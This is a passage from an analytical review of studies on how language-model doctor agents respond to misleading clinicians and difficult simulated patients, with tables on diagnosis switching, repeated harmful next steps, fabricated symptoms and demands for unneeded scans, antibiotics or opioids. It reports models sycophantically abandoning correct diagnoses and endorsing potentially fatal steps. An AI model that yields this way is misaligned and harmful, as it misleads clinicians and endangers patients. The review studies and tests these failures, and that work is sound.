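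Other experiments define losing a diagnosis differently. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) applies pressure over several turns and counts a failure if an initially correct diagnosis is wrong after any of them, even if the model later returns to it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* counts a failure only if the model switches from a correct answer to the wrong diagnosis in the prompt. Lopez and colleagues had a judge model decide whether the model kept its diagnosis or sided with the clinician, which omits switches to a third disease, as happened in *ROUNDS*. When clinicians' advice in that study turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, the new diagnosis was the suggested one in 97.2% of cases for the medical model MedGemma-27B but only 49.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

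### What each profile means for 100 cases

Whether a model benefits from conforming to the clinician depends on how often the clinician is wrong. Suppose a model starts with 60 correct diagnoses out of 100, the clinician's errors are unrelated to the model's, and the clinician argues whenever the two disagree.

If the clinician is wrong in 10 cases, the two will both be right in 54 and both wrong in 4. The clinician argues against a correct diagnosis in 6 cases and against a wrong one in 36. GPT-4o corrects all 36 errors and gives up practically all of the 6 correct diagnoses, so it finishes with 90 right. GPT-5 with reasoning keeps between 5 and 6 of its correct diagnoses but corrects only 9 or 10 errors, so it finishes with 69. The same calculation with a clinician who is wrong in 40 cases gives the last column:

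| Final diagnosis taken from | Clinician wrong in 10 of 100 | Clinician wrong in 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 90 | 60 |
| Model before the argument | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 61 |
| GPT-5, chat version | 88 | 70 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 69 | 65 |

GPT-4o matches the clinician's accuracy in both columns, so consulting it adds almost nothing. GPT-5 with reasoning is more accurate than GPT-4o only when the clinician is wrong in more than about 35% of cases. The chat version of GPT-5, which is neither very conformist nor very rigid, is the most accurate with the weaker clinician and almost as accurate as GPT-4o with the stronger one.

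A doctor may want only a warning from the model, without adopting its final answer. The better clinician makes 10 errors, and the model starts out right in 6 of them. After seeing the clinician's argument, GPT-5 with reasoning still correctly disagrees in nearly all of those 6, while GPT-4o does so in almost none. But GPT-5 with reasoning also keeps a wrong diagnosis in about 27 cases where the clinician is right. With roughly five false alarms for every true one, a busy doctor would probably start to ignore the warnings. With the weaker clinician, there would be about 22 true alarms and 18 false ones.

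These totals rest on generous assumptions. In practice, clinicians and models tend to make errors in the same hard cases, so they would catch fewer of each other's errors. The models also don't all start at 60%, and few clinicians present five polished reasons for a mistaken diagnosis.

### Reasons, plausibility and rank

Lopez and colleagues used three grades of distractor. A high-quality distractor is a diagnosis that the journal's experts found hard to dismiss. A low-quality one conflicts with the available findings, and a poor-quality one is a beginner's idea that was not on the experts' list. In 20 of 21 configurations, the model abandoned a correct diagnosis more often for a high-quality distractor than for the weaker ones. The exception was Llama 3.3, which switched at least 95.7% of the time for all three grades. GPT-4o adopted high-quality distractors more often than weaker ones,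 but it still adopted poor-quality ones in 78.5% of cases.

The susceptibility figures in the tables above come from high-quality distractors, so they describe the hardest test. A specialist who had seen only the opening description might find some of the changed diagnoses reasonable.

Adding reasons to the high-quality distractor had opposite effects in different models:

| Model | Misled by a bare claim | Misled by a claim with five reasons |
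|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, chat version (2025) | 16.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct (2025) | 16.5% | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 73.9% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 44.2% | 33.9% |

Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude models examine reasons critically when given them but treat a claim without reasons as the judgment of an authority, though they note that their experiment can't confirm this. The difference disappeared in Opus 4.5 when it used extended reasoning with a large reasoning budget.

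Manczak and colleagues found a similar pattern with follow-up messages, in which bare suggestions greatly reduced the accuracy of the older Claude Sonnet 4 but barely affected GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after a neutral request to reconsider. Lopez and colleagues did not include such a request, so part of Sonnet 4.5's 73.9% may come from being asked again rather than from what the clinician proposed.

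If a bare claim works through authority, the speaker's rank should matter. In the main comparison in *ROUNDS*, wrong advice from clinicians lowered accuracy more than the same advice from laypeople, with a gap of 14 points, but the two messages also differed in other wording. When a control run with GPT-5-mini (2025) changed only the description of the speaker, final accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with laypeople, a gap about half as large.

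A text's format can also lend it authority. CNA's *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* describes a study of 20 models published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. The models accepted a false recommendation almost 47% of the time when it appeared in a hospital discharge note and 9% of the time when it came from Reddit. The false claims also differed, since the Reddit posts contained well-known health myths, so format can't explain the whole gap.

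Agreement among clinicians has a strong effect even in newer models. *ROUNDS* describes a panel of five clinicians, of whom one to four support the correct diagnosis and the rest support a wrong one. When the number supporting the correct diagnosis increased from one to four, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 96.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 cases) and from 46.0% to 96.3% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model (200 cases). With only one clinician supporting the correct diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose to 63.8% when each panel member had a separate statement instead of one sentence summarizing the vote.

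In this experiment, the researchers assigned the votes and provided no new findings with them, so a model that had already reached the right diagnosis from the full evidence had no clinical reason to change it. Following the majority would be sensible if five doctors had examined the patient independently. Neither Lopez and colleagues nor *ROUNDS* tested the flagship models of autumn 2026.

### Harmful next steps

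A wrong recommendation can hurt a patient even if the diagnosis is right. Lopez and colleagues wrote 259 inappropriate next steps for the adversarial clinician, and experienced clinicians rated the harm each could do on a World Health Organization scale. For the 114 steps that two clinicians rated, the ratings agreed 78.1% of the time, and the researchers kept the more severe rating when the two differed. They then removed 13 harmless steps, leaving 246.

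The next table averages over all 21 configurations. The number of steps at each level follows from the published percentages:

| Possible harm | Steps | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models repeated the more dangerous steps less often, but on average they still repeated about nine of the 27 potentially fatal ones at least once. A step counts as repeated only if the model endorses it as part of its own plan, so a warning against it doesn't count. The percentages include steps that a model might have recommended anyway, such as antibiotics for a patient with a fever. Lopez and colleagues separately measured the change from the model's own answers.

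Neither column gives the risk a doctor faces when reading a single answer. If a step has a 10% chance of appearing in each answer, the doctor's risk is 10%, but the step has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers and almost no chance of appearing in more than half of them.

### What reduces the harm

Lopez and colleagues tried three changes of wording with the chat version of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning. The first told the model it was working with an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes. The second added a statement in which the clinician admitted to low confidence and asked the model not to let their reasoning affect its conclusions. The third combined the two.

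All three largely restored the correct diagnosis to the model's list after adversarial context. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, had dropped from 70.5% to 67.3%, and the two versions with the clinician's statement raised it to 73.0% and 73.6%. They did less to restore the correct diagnosis to first place, where only Sonnet 4.5 clearly improved.

Expert context still helped after all three changes, even when the expert asked the model to disregard the advice. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend much on trust in the clinician, and that naming the right disease may be enough. The expert both expressed doubt and told the model to work independently, so testing the doubt alone would show whether ordinary hedging by a doctor has the same effect.

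The supplement's example of this remedy probably contains a copying error. The adversarial clinician's message should omit pernicious anemia, the correct diagnosis, but the version with the added statement lists it, along with the expert's next steps. If the models had received such messages, the remedy would have worked by giving them the answer. That is unlikely, because Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis in only about 73% of runs with this remedy, compared with about 90% when the clinician's list contained it.

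The new wording also made the three models repeat fewer harmful steps, but the reduction was smallest for potentially fatal ones. The share of moderately harmful steps that appeared at least once fell from 53.5% to 19.0%, while the share of potentially fatal steps fell from 29.6% to 23.5%. GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 potentially fatal steps when no remedy was used and between 10 and 14 when one was. Lopez and colleagues report results for these remedies only with the clinician's lists, so they don't show whether the remedies would also make a model harder to correct when a clinician argues for the right diagnosis.

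More reasoning protected the list of diagnoses better than it protected models in an argument. In the reasoning version of GPT-5, adversarial context lowered inclusion of the correct diagnosis by 5.5 points at the minimal reasoning setting and by 1.7 points at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5, however, lost more with the smallest reasoning allowance (5.2 points) than without extended reasoning (3.1 points), though it lost only 0.8 points with the largest allowance.

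The last remedy is a majority filter, which asks the model the same question 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Lopez and colleagues report that it removes 83.5% of the potentially fatal steps that the models repeated, reducing the rate from 32.1% to 5.3% in the table above. The baseline for this reduction is every step that appeared in any of the 20 answers, so the improvement over one ordinary answer would be smaller.

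The filter also discards good advice. Of 214 helpful steps that the expert clinician recommended, it kept 73.1% on average and removed 20.5%; the models had never repeated the other 6.4%. For the Gemini models, which were the least likely to repeat harmful steps, the filter kept only 51.4% to 55.1% of the helpful ones. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it kept more than 93%, but it also let through about 30% of the potentially fatal steps because these models repeated the clinician's advice so consistently.

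## False or slanted information from the patient

Unlike a clinician's wrong opinion, symptoms that a patient invents or hides change the patient's own account, and the doctor agent may have little else to go on. Luo and colleagues built MedDialBench, published in April 2026, to find out which kinds of difficult patient do the most damage and how the damage grows with severity.

Luo and colleagues divided patient behavior into five areas: how consistent the patient's story is, how well they understand the illness, how clearly they speak, how much they disclose, and how they treat the doctor. Each area has a cooperative level and two difficult ones, moderate and extreme, which makes ten difficult behaviors. Adding six pairs of extreme behaviors and a fully cooperative baseline brought the total to 17 configurations. Five models each interviewed 85 patients in every configuration, for a total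 of 7,225 dialogues.

Problems with consistency and understanding count as information pollution, where the patient makes false or distorted statements. Poor disclosure and a difficult attitude count as information deficit, where the patient withholds facts. Unclear speech belongs to neither group.

Claude Opus 4.5 plays every patient, using 8 to 16 facts from the case and a script for the patient's behavior. The doctor agent can ask questions for up to 20 turns and then names a disease. Unlike in AgentClinic, it gets no examination findings or test results, so it can detect a false symptom only from the patient's own account.

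### Fabricated symptoms do the most harm

The table averages the accuracies of the five models. The last column counts the models with a statistically significant loss on McNemar's test.

| Patient's behavior | Kind | Accuracy | Change | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (baseline) | | 78.8% | | |
| Occasionally contradicts itself | Pollution | 75.8% | −3.1 pp | 0 |
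| Fabricates symptoms | Pollution | 56.5% | −22.4 pp | 5 |
| Partly misunderstands the illness | Pollution | 73.0% | −5.9 pp | 1 |
| Denies findings completely | Pollution | 68.5% | −10.3 pp | 2 |
| Reluctant | Deficit | 76.0% | −2.8 pp | 0 |
| Withholds facts | Deficit | 68.9% | −9.9 pp | 2 |
| Impatient | Deficit | 72.2% | −6.6 pp | 1 |
| Dominant | Deficit | 70.6% | −8.2 pp | 1 |
| Vague | Unclear speech | 79.5% | +0.7 pp | 0 |
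| Incoherent | Unclear speech | 81.2% | +2.4 pp | 0 |

Fabricating symptoms was the only patient behavior that significantly lowered accuracy in all five models, with losses from 18.8 percentage points (GPT-5.4) to 30.6 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Withholding facts also lowered accuracy in all five, but the loss was significant in only two. With 85 cases, the test can easily miss a loss of that size. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 got eight fewer diagnoses right when the patient withheld facts, but the difference was not significant.

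Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that pollution produces drops 1.7 to 3.4 times as large as deficit does. Those figures compare fabricating with withholding. Complete denial is also a form of pollution, but on average it caused about as large a drop as withholding did. The large difference is therefore between inventing symptoms and the other behaviors of difficult patients.

Incoherent patients did not significantly harm diagnosis, perhaps because they gave long replies, which revealed slightly more of the facts than the cooperative patient's did. Luo and colleagues point out that a patient who is both unclear and brief might be harder to diagnose.

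The vague and incoherent patients also help to check the baseline. Keeping only the cases that at least one model had solved could have inflated baseline accuracy through regression to the mean. If so, accuracy should have dropped when the models met the same patients again with only their manner of speech changed, but it didn't.

All these figures exclude the 22 cases that no model solved. If the models would fail those cases with every kind of patient, including them would put the losses from fabrication at 15.0 to 24.3 points.

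Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest baseline accuracy, at 90.6%, but it kept the smallest share of its correct diagnoses when the patient fabricated symptoms: 66%, compared with 71% to 77% for the other models. It was the only model that used extended reasoning, which protected models from bad advice in other experiments. Reasoning may help less against false facts, because a valid argument from a false symptom can still lead to the wrong disease, but one model is too few to tell.

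### What further questions can recover

Withheld facts are still in the patient agent's file. For the patient with harmless vertigo, the withholding script hides 9 of 15 facts, including that the attack was brief and began when the patient changed position. The patient agent reveals them if the doctor agent asks directly, explains why the question matters and offers reassurance. A doctor agent that keeps asking can therefore learn most of the facts.

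If a model doesn't uncover what a patient is concealing, it may reason well from too little information. One patient with hemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder, concealed bruises, swollen joints and a family history. The models diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction, which was reasonable given what they had been told.

A fabricated symptom is harder to correct by asking questions. In some scripts, persistent questioning leads the patient agent to correct a false statement, but the doctor agent still has to work out which version is true. Luo and colleagues conclude that this requires evidence from outside the conversation, either from an examination, laboratory results or medical records.

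They support this by comparing accuracy with coverage, the share of the patient's facts that came out in the dialogue. Fabrication reduced coverage by 6 percentage points but accuracy by 22. Withholding and dominance reduced coverage by about 8 points and accuracy by 8 to 10. If missing facts lower accuracy about as much under fabrication as under withholding and dominance, they would account for 6 to 8 points of the 22-point drop, and the false statements themselves would account for the remaining 15 or so.

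The comparison between models is less convincing. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 typically used 17 or 18 turns, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 9 to 11. The two more persistent models lost less coverage when a patient was both withholding and dominant (12 to 14 points, against 16 to 18). But they also lost less accuracy to fabrication (about 19 and 20 points, against 22 and 31). Because the five models differ in much more than persistence, a better test would be to run the same model with a limit of 10 questions and then 20.

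The content of the questions may matter more than their number. In a case of neuroleptic malignant syndrome, the drug reaction from the earlier encephalitis transcript, the patient agent denied findings and invented a pounding headache and a neck that hurt when looking down. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. The fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about medication, learned that the patient took haloperidol and made the correct diagnosis despite the false symptoms. GPT-5.4, which usually asks almost twice as many questions as Claude, never asked about medication.

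### When two behaviors combine

A patient can be difficult in two ways at once, and the combined harm may be greater than the separate effects predict. Luo and colleagues measure this with an observed-to-expected ratio. They assume that if two behaviors act independently, each preserves a fixed fraction of the correct diagnoses:

expected accuracy = accuracy with behavior A × accuracy with behavior B / baseline accuracy

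The five models' average diagnostic accuracy is 78.8% at baseline, 56.5% with fabrication alone, and 81.2% with incoherence alone. Accuracy is therefore 72% of the baseline with fabrication and 103% with incoherence. If these effects multiplied, accuracy with both would be 56.5 × 81.2 / 78.8, or 58.2%. The actual accuracy was 40.9%, which is 0.70 times the expected value.

| Pair of behaviors | Expected | Observed | Ratio |
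|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating and incoherent | 58.2% | 40.9% | 0.70 |
| Fabricating and denying | 49.1% | 37.4% | 0.78 |
| Fabricating and withholding | 49.4% | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| Withholding and incoherent | 71.0% | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| Withholding and denying | 59.9% | 60.0% | 0.99 |
| Withholding and dominant | 61.7% | 67.3% | 1.09 |

The last column gives the published ratios. These are averages of the individual models' ratios, so in two rows they differ slightly from the result of dividing one column by the other. Counting the 22 excluded cases as failures throughout would not change the ratios, because all four accuracies would shrink by the same factor.

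Only the pairs that include fabrication fall well below 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception to this pattern, which Luo and colleagues describe as consistent. Its accuracy with a patient who both fabricated and withheld information was 52.9%, slightly above the 50.7% predicted from its results for each behavior separately.

They also counted the cases that a model had solved in the baseline and with each of two behaviors separately. When the two behaviors were combined, the model failed 35% to 44% of these cases if one behavior was fabrication, and 11% to 16% otherwise. Each model held only one dialogue per case and configuration, and a second run might have ended differently. The lower range gives a rough idea of how many diagnoses would change just from repeating a run.

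The vertigo patient shows how fabricating and withholding facts can reinforce each other. All five models made the correct diagnosis when the patient did only one of the two. In the appendix's fairly mild fabricating script, the patient first claims that the attack lasted 10 to 15 minutes but later agrees that it was closer to three. When the patient also withheld facts, the true duration never came out, and four models wrongly diagnosed a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

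Qwen 3.5 Plus diagnosed the case correctly by asking whether the attack began immediately after a change of head position, such as rolling over in bed. It then carried out a positional test that brought the vertigo back. The patient agent's facts include no examination findings, so it presumably made up this result, which was accurate in this case.

Luo and colleagues explain the interaction this way: fabrication fills gaps in the information with a coherent false story. This fits the vertigo case but doesn't explain why incoherence had the strongest interaction, since an incoherent patient leaves no extra gaps and coverage rises a little. Perhaps contradictions that would normally expose an invented symptom are easier to overlook when everything the patient says is confused.

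### A favored diagnosis without invented facts

Many patients make nothing up but have already decided what is wrong with them. Zuo and colleagues tested language models with such biased patients in an experiment published in June 2026. Diagnostic accuracy fell by between 7.0 percentage points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 39.0 points (GPT-3.5), with drops of 19.5 to 25.8 points for three other small models.

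Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *The Patient Is Always Right?* tests nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the current free versions of two widely used assistants. Each model reads the full case and lists five diagnoses. The patient then insists on one disease for three turns without mentioning any new symptom, so only the pressure can change the answer.

When the patient favored a plausible but wrong diagnosis, the models made it their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 (10.7%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (15.7%) did so much less often, but their accuracy on MedQA cases still fell by about 12 points each. Across the nine models, the drop ranged from 11.3 to 31.9 points.

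Some models accepted invented diseases such as "Avernex syndrome". Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, did so in half of its conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

Adoption rates measure only part of the effect. When the patient suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to a disease that nobody had suggested. When a control patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the nine models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. Most models changed it least often after a neutral follow-up question, so the extra turn alone doesn't account for the effect. Zuo and colleagues didn't test a patient who only expressed doubt, so their figures don't separate the effect of suggesting a particular diagnosis from the effect of disagreeing with the model.

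### Warnings, temperature and a second model

Zuo and colleagues tried three changes to the doctor agent's instructions:

- An instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients in all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.
- A warning to look for bias in the patient's statements changed accuracy by anything from −2.5 to +7.8 points.
- An instruction to separate objective from subjective information step by step changed it by −7.0 to +2.5 points.

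These are small effects beside most of the losses. GPT-3.5 regained at most 7.8 of the 39 points it had lost.

Zuo and colleagues also lowered the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. With biased patients, this did not consistently help the stronger models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's score fell another 13.3 points. They suggest that when the patient's story makes a wrong diagnosis the most likely continuation, a less random model produces it more reliably.

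The last remedy Zuo and colleagues tried worked much better. One model talked to the patient, and then the reasoning model o1-mini read the transcript and made the diagnosis. The researchers attribute the improvement to separating conversation from diagnosis, and they recommend this approach.

| Model that talks to the biased patient | Same model diagnoses | o1-mini diagnoses | Loss due to patient bias when o1-mini diagnoses |
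|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.0% | 63.7% | 14.8 pp |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 65.8% | 12.5 pp |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 67.2% | 10.6 pp |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% | 11.2 pp |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% | 5.5 pp |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% | 12.4 pp |
| o1-mini | 85.1% | | 2.1 pp |

Most of the remedy's benefit probably came from using a stronger model. Even without the remedy, each model gave its diagnosis in a separate step after the conversation, using the complete transcript, so the remedy changed only which model took that step. o1-mini was most accurate when it did everything itself, and its accuracy was 10 to 21 points lower when another model talked to the patient.

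Zuo and colleagues report that the remedy recovers about 90% to 140% of the accuracy lost to bias in every model except GPT-4o. Part of this recovery reflects o1-mini's general advantage, since it is also better at diagnosing unbiased patients. The last column of the table removes that advantage by comparing biased with unbiased patients when o1-mini diagnoses both. In that comparison, patient bias still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points. For GPT-4o, it lowered accuracy by 12.4 points with the remedy and 8.5 without it.

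A likely reason is that the transcript includes the first model's replies, so any agreement with the patient is passed on to the model that reads it. Zuo and colleagues also suspect that weaker models reinforce the patient's story while taking the history. Giving o1-mini only the patient's side of the conversation could test this.

*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for separation, using a different design. Its language model only phrases questions and turns the patient's answers into structured entries. A conventional statistical program uses a table of how common each symptom is in each disease to update the probability of every disease after each answer. The program then picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, and stops when one disease is probable enough.

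In one test, the researchers filled the table entirely with estimates from a frontier language model and compared the system with the same model working alone. The system did better, which they attribute to its design because both had the same source of medical knowledge.

A patient who insists on a diagnosis should not sway such a program, since an opinion is not one of the symptoms in its table. But an invented symptom can mislead it. If slurred speech is four times as common in disease A as in disease B, a confident report of it multiplies the odds of A against B by four, whether or not it is true. Kesmen and colleagues report that the advantage persists with adversarial patients, but these patients vary in personality, language skill, memory and level of confusion. A patient scripted to imitate another disease would be a harder test.

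### Contradictions in recorded consultations

The simulated patients described so far follow scripts that keep them difficult throughout. Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, instead collected difficult moments from existing English and Chinese consultations, some real and some role-played. Their benchmark, CPB-Bench, has 692 dialogues covering four behaviors: contradictory information (91 dialogues), false medical claims (65), self-diagnosis (275) and resistance to care (261). Each dialogue stops at the difficult statement, and the model writes the doctor's next reply.

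These results measure whether that reply handles the statement safely, not whether the diagnosis is accurate. A reply to a contradiction fails, for example, if it uses the patient's information without clearing up the inconsistency. In one such contradiction, a parent said they had given their baby some millet porridge, then said they had not introduced any new foods.

The better models rarely failed. GPT-5 failed twice, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, failed 68 times. Across all 11 models, 10% of replies to contradictions failed, compared with 1.3% of replies to the other three behaviors. The true rates may be higher because human reviewers checked only the replies that GPT-4o had flagged.

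When Li and colleagues continued the 189 failed dialogues with a simulated patient, the models corrected the failure in only four. More turns help when they bring true new evidence, as in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, but the simulated patients in Li and colleagues' study had no new facts pointing to the overlooked contradiction.

In a further test, Li and colleagues edited dialogues so that the patient reported a dangerous or impossible measurement as if nothing were wrong. The idea came from a patient who described a blood sugar of 800, many times the normal level, as "under control". GPT-4 failed to challenge 31 of 50 such statements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to challenge 9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to challenge 2. Models can therefore detect some false information from the conversation alone, without lab results, and newer models are mostly better at it.

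Li and colleagues also measured what warnings cost, which Zuo and colleagues did not. They told the models exactly which four failures to avoid, and then gave the same warning in 352 ordinary dialogues where the patient had said nothing problematic. GPT-4o counted the results:

| Model | Failures without and with the warning | Unnecessary corrections without and with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 6 |
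| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 → 5 | 0 → 23 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 10 → 2 | 0 → 58 |
| GPT-4 | 30 → 1 | 3 → 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 → 29 | 4 → 141 |

The warning worked, but it also led the models to correct patients who had made no mistake. GPT-4 did this in 13% of the ordinary dialogues. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased failures in most models. In GPT-4o-mini, failures rose from 16 to 40, and this model had also lost the most from the step-by-step instruction in the experiment by Zuo and colleagues.

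### Requests for the wrong treatment

A doctor agent can get the diagnosis right and still agree to the wrong treatment. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates emergency patients who demand something that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a migraine-type headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or opioids for a recent back strain. The doctor agent's instructions include the relevant guideline but also describe patient satisfaction as important. The patient keeps returning to the request over ten exchanges, and the outcome measured is whether the doctor agent agrees to it.

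The study tested 19 models in 1,425 encounters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, while Mistral Medium 3.1 always did. Newer models did not reliably give in less often. GPT-5 Mini gave in 46.7% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the older GPT-4.1 Nano. A panel of three models judged the outcomes. Two physicians independently reviewed 95 of the conversations and agreed almost perfectly with the panel on whether the doctor agent had given in.

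The models agreed to 44.0% of requests for scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. Peng and colleagues suggest that training text describes the dangers of opioids more vividly than the diffuse harms of an unnecessary scan. However, there was only one patient per treatment, so the difference could also come from the details of the three cases.

The overall rates are also hard to interpret because each model met only the same three patients, 25 times each. GPT-5 gave in 17.3% of the time, but all 13 of those failures involved the headache patient, who got the scan in about half of the encounters. *MedPRESS* (August 2026) is a broader benchmark, with 600 cases on 60 topics in which a user presses the model to endorse an unsafe belief.

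The patient's choice of tactic made little difference. Fear, stories about friends, persistence, treating the request as already settled and citing supposed studies each succeeded in between 35.1% and 39.3% of encounters. Peng and colleagues note that they could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more between tactics, so smaller differences may exist.

A model that resists pressure from patients may still defer to clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in to these patients, but in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, it usually abandoned a correct diagnosis when a clinician asserted a plausible alternative without giving evidence.

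## How uncertainty responds and how it is measured

Several experiments try to measure the model's uncertainty as well as its accuracy, because accuracy alone doesn't capture differences that a clinician reading the answer would want to know about. For example, two doctor agents can give the same wrong diagnosis, one after ordering extra tests and arguing with the specialist, and the other without any sign of doubt.

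Researchers sometimes measure uncertainty indirectly, by counting the tests the doctor agent orders, the diagnoses it considers and its disagreements with the specialist, or by tracking how much its working diagnosis changes from one turn to the next. All of these may increase when a model is unsure, but they can increase for other reasons too. For example, a careful doctor will order a test to confirm a diagnosis she is nearly certain of.

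Direct measures put a number on the diagnosis itself:

- Stated confidence is the figure a model gives for how sure it is, such as 80%.
- Agreement over repeated runs is the share of reruns of a case that end in the same diagnosis.
- Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the candidate diagnoses.
- Calibration compares confidence with accuracy over many cases. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are right.

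### A wrong hint can make a model more certain

Suppose the doctor agent in the invented Graves' disease case has narrowed the possibilities to three. A colleague then recommends psychiatry, and the probabilities shift towards panic disorder:

| | Before the hint | After the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Graves' disease (correct) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Panic disorder | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Adrenal tumour | 0.20 | 0.05 |
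| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 1.54 |

Entropy is the sum of each probability p multiplied by log₂(1/p). Before the hint, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.49 bits. The maximum for three diagnoses is 1.58 bits, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is 0, when one is certain. The hint halves the entropy, so the agent becomes less uncertain while its diagnosis gets worse.

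The Brier score reveals the problem because it takes the correct answer into account. It adds up the squared differences between each diagnosis's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 2. The score is (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 before the hint and (0.1 − 1)² + 0.85² + 0.05² = 1.54 after it. An agent that had no idea and gave each disease a probability of one third would score 0.67.

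Calculating a Brier score requires knowing the correct diagnosis, so researchers can do it in a simulated clinic but a clinician with a real patient can't. The clinician can calculate entropy if the system reports probabilities, but entropy doesn't show whether the system's certainty comes from evidence or from a colleague's remark.

### What the fault-point experiment counted

Liu and colleagues report that wrong suggestions led the doctor agent to request more tests and disagree more often with the specialist, which they take as signs of uncertainty. Correct suggestions made the agent more likely to settle on a diagnosis early, sometimes without consulting the specialist, which they call premature closure. They give no figures for these changes at fault points, so the size of the changes is unknown.

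The closest figures come from the runs in which the suggestion always arrived between the patient interview and the specialist consultation:

| Suggestion at the fixed moment | Tests per case | Diagnoses considered |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Correct | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Incorrect | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Correct, with reasons | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Incorrect, with reasons | 0.8 | 6.5 |

Wrong suggestions did not increase testing here, but this isn't a fair check of the claim because the suggestions arrived after the doctor agent would normally have finished ordering tests.

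The turn limit also affects testing, much of which the doctor agent leaves until the end. What appear to be running totals in the appendix rise from 0.58 tests per case after nine turns to 0.81 after ten, so more than a quarter of the tests come on the last turn with the patient. The turn limit may explain these late tests just as well as doubt does.

A separate model counts the diagnoses considered by reading the dialogue between the doctor agent and the specialist and listing every disease they mention. If they discuss the suggested disease, the count can go up by one even if the doctor agent is no less sure of its own diagnosis. That alone could explain the increase from 5.8 to 6.5. The nine biased suggestions at fault points fit this explanation, since each raised the average by less than one disease, from a baseline of 8.75 to between 8.84 and 9.68.

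The same judge model counts disagreements and decides whether the doctor agent jumped to a conclusion. If the agent skips the specialist, no disagreement can be counted, so a suggestion that shortens the consultation will automatically reduce the count. The judge also has no independent standard for how much evidence is enough. It needs one to call an early stop premature, because an agent that has just received a correct diagnosis with good reasons may be right to stop.

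### Testing under standing bias instructions

Hassan and colleagues publish test counts for every bias. With the 22 cognitive instructions, the doctor agent ordered an average of 0.55 tests per MedQA case, up from 0.48 without bias. On the NEJM cases, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.49. Over 25 cases, that is about two more tests on MedQA and four fewer on NEJM. Both changes are smaller than the standard error of the baseline (the typical sampling error of an average), which was 0.13 tests on MedQA and 0.19 on NEJM.

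Across the 22 instructions on MedQA, tests per case and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). The gambler's fallacy instruction doubled testing to 1.00 per case, but its loss of accuracy was close to the average.

The premature closure instruction lowered MedQA accuracy most, yet tests rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.56, and diagnoses considered rose from 5.88 to 6.20. This is the most surprising case, because both counts should have fallen if the instruction had cut the work-up short. The counts therefore don't show what went wrong in those consultations.

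### Asking the model how sure it is

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 direct measures of confidence. Some use the probabilities of the words the model writes, some use agreement between repeated answers, and some ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The study gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 increasing amounts of the information in each case, from 1% to 100%, and checked how confidence changed alongside accuracy.

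Word probabilities can mislead because models write long medical terms in pieces. In one wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", only the first piece, "Ant", had a low probability. The remaining pieces were almost certain to follow, which raised the average probability to 0.754.

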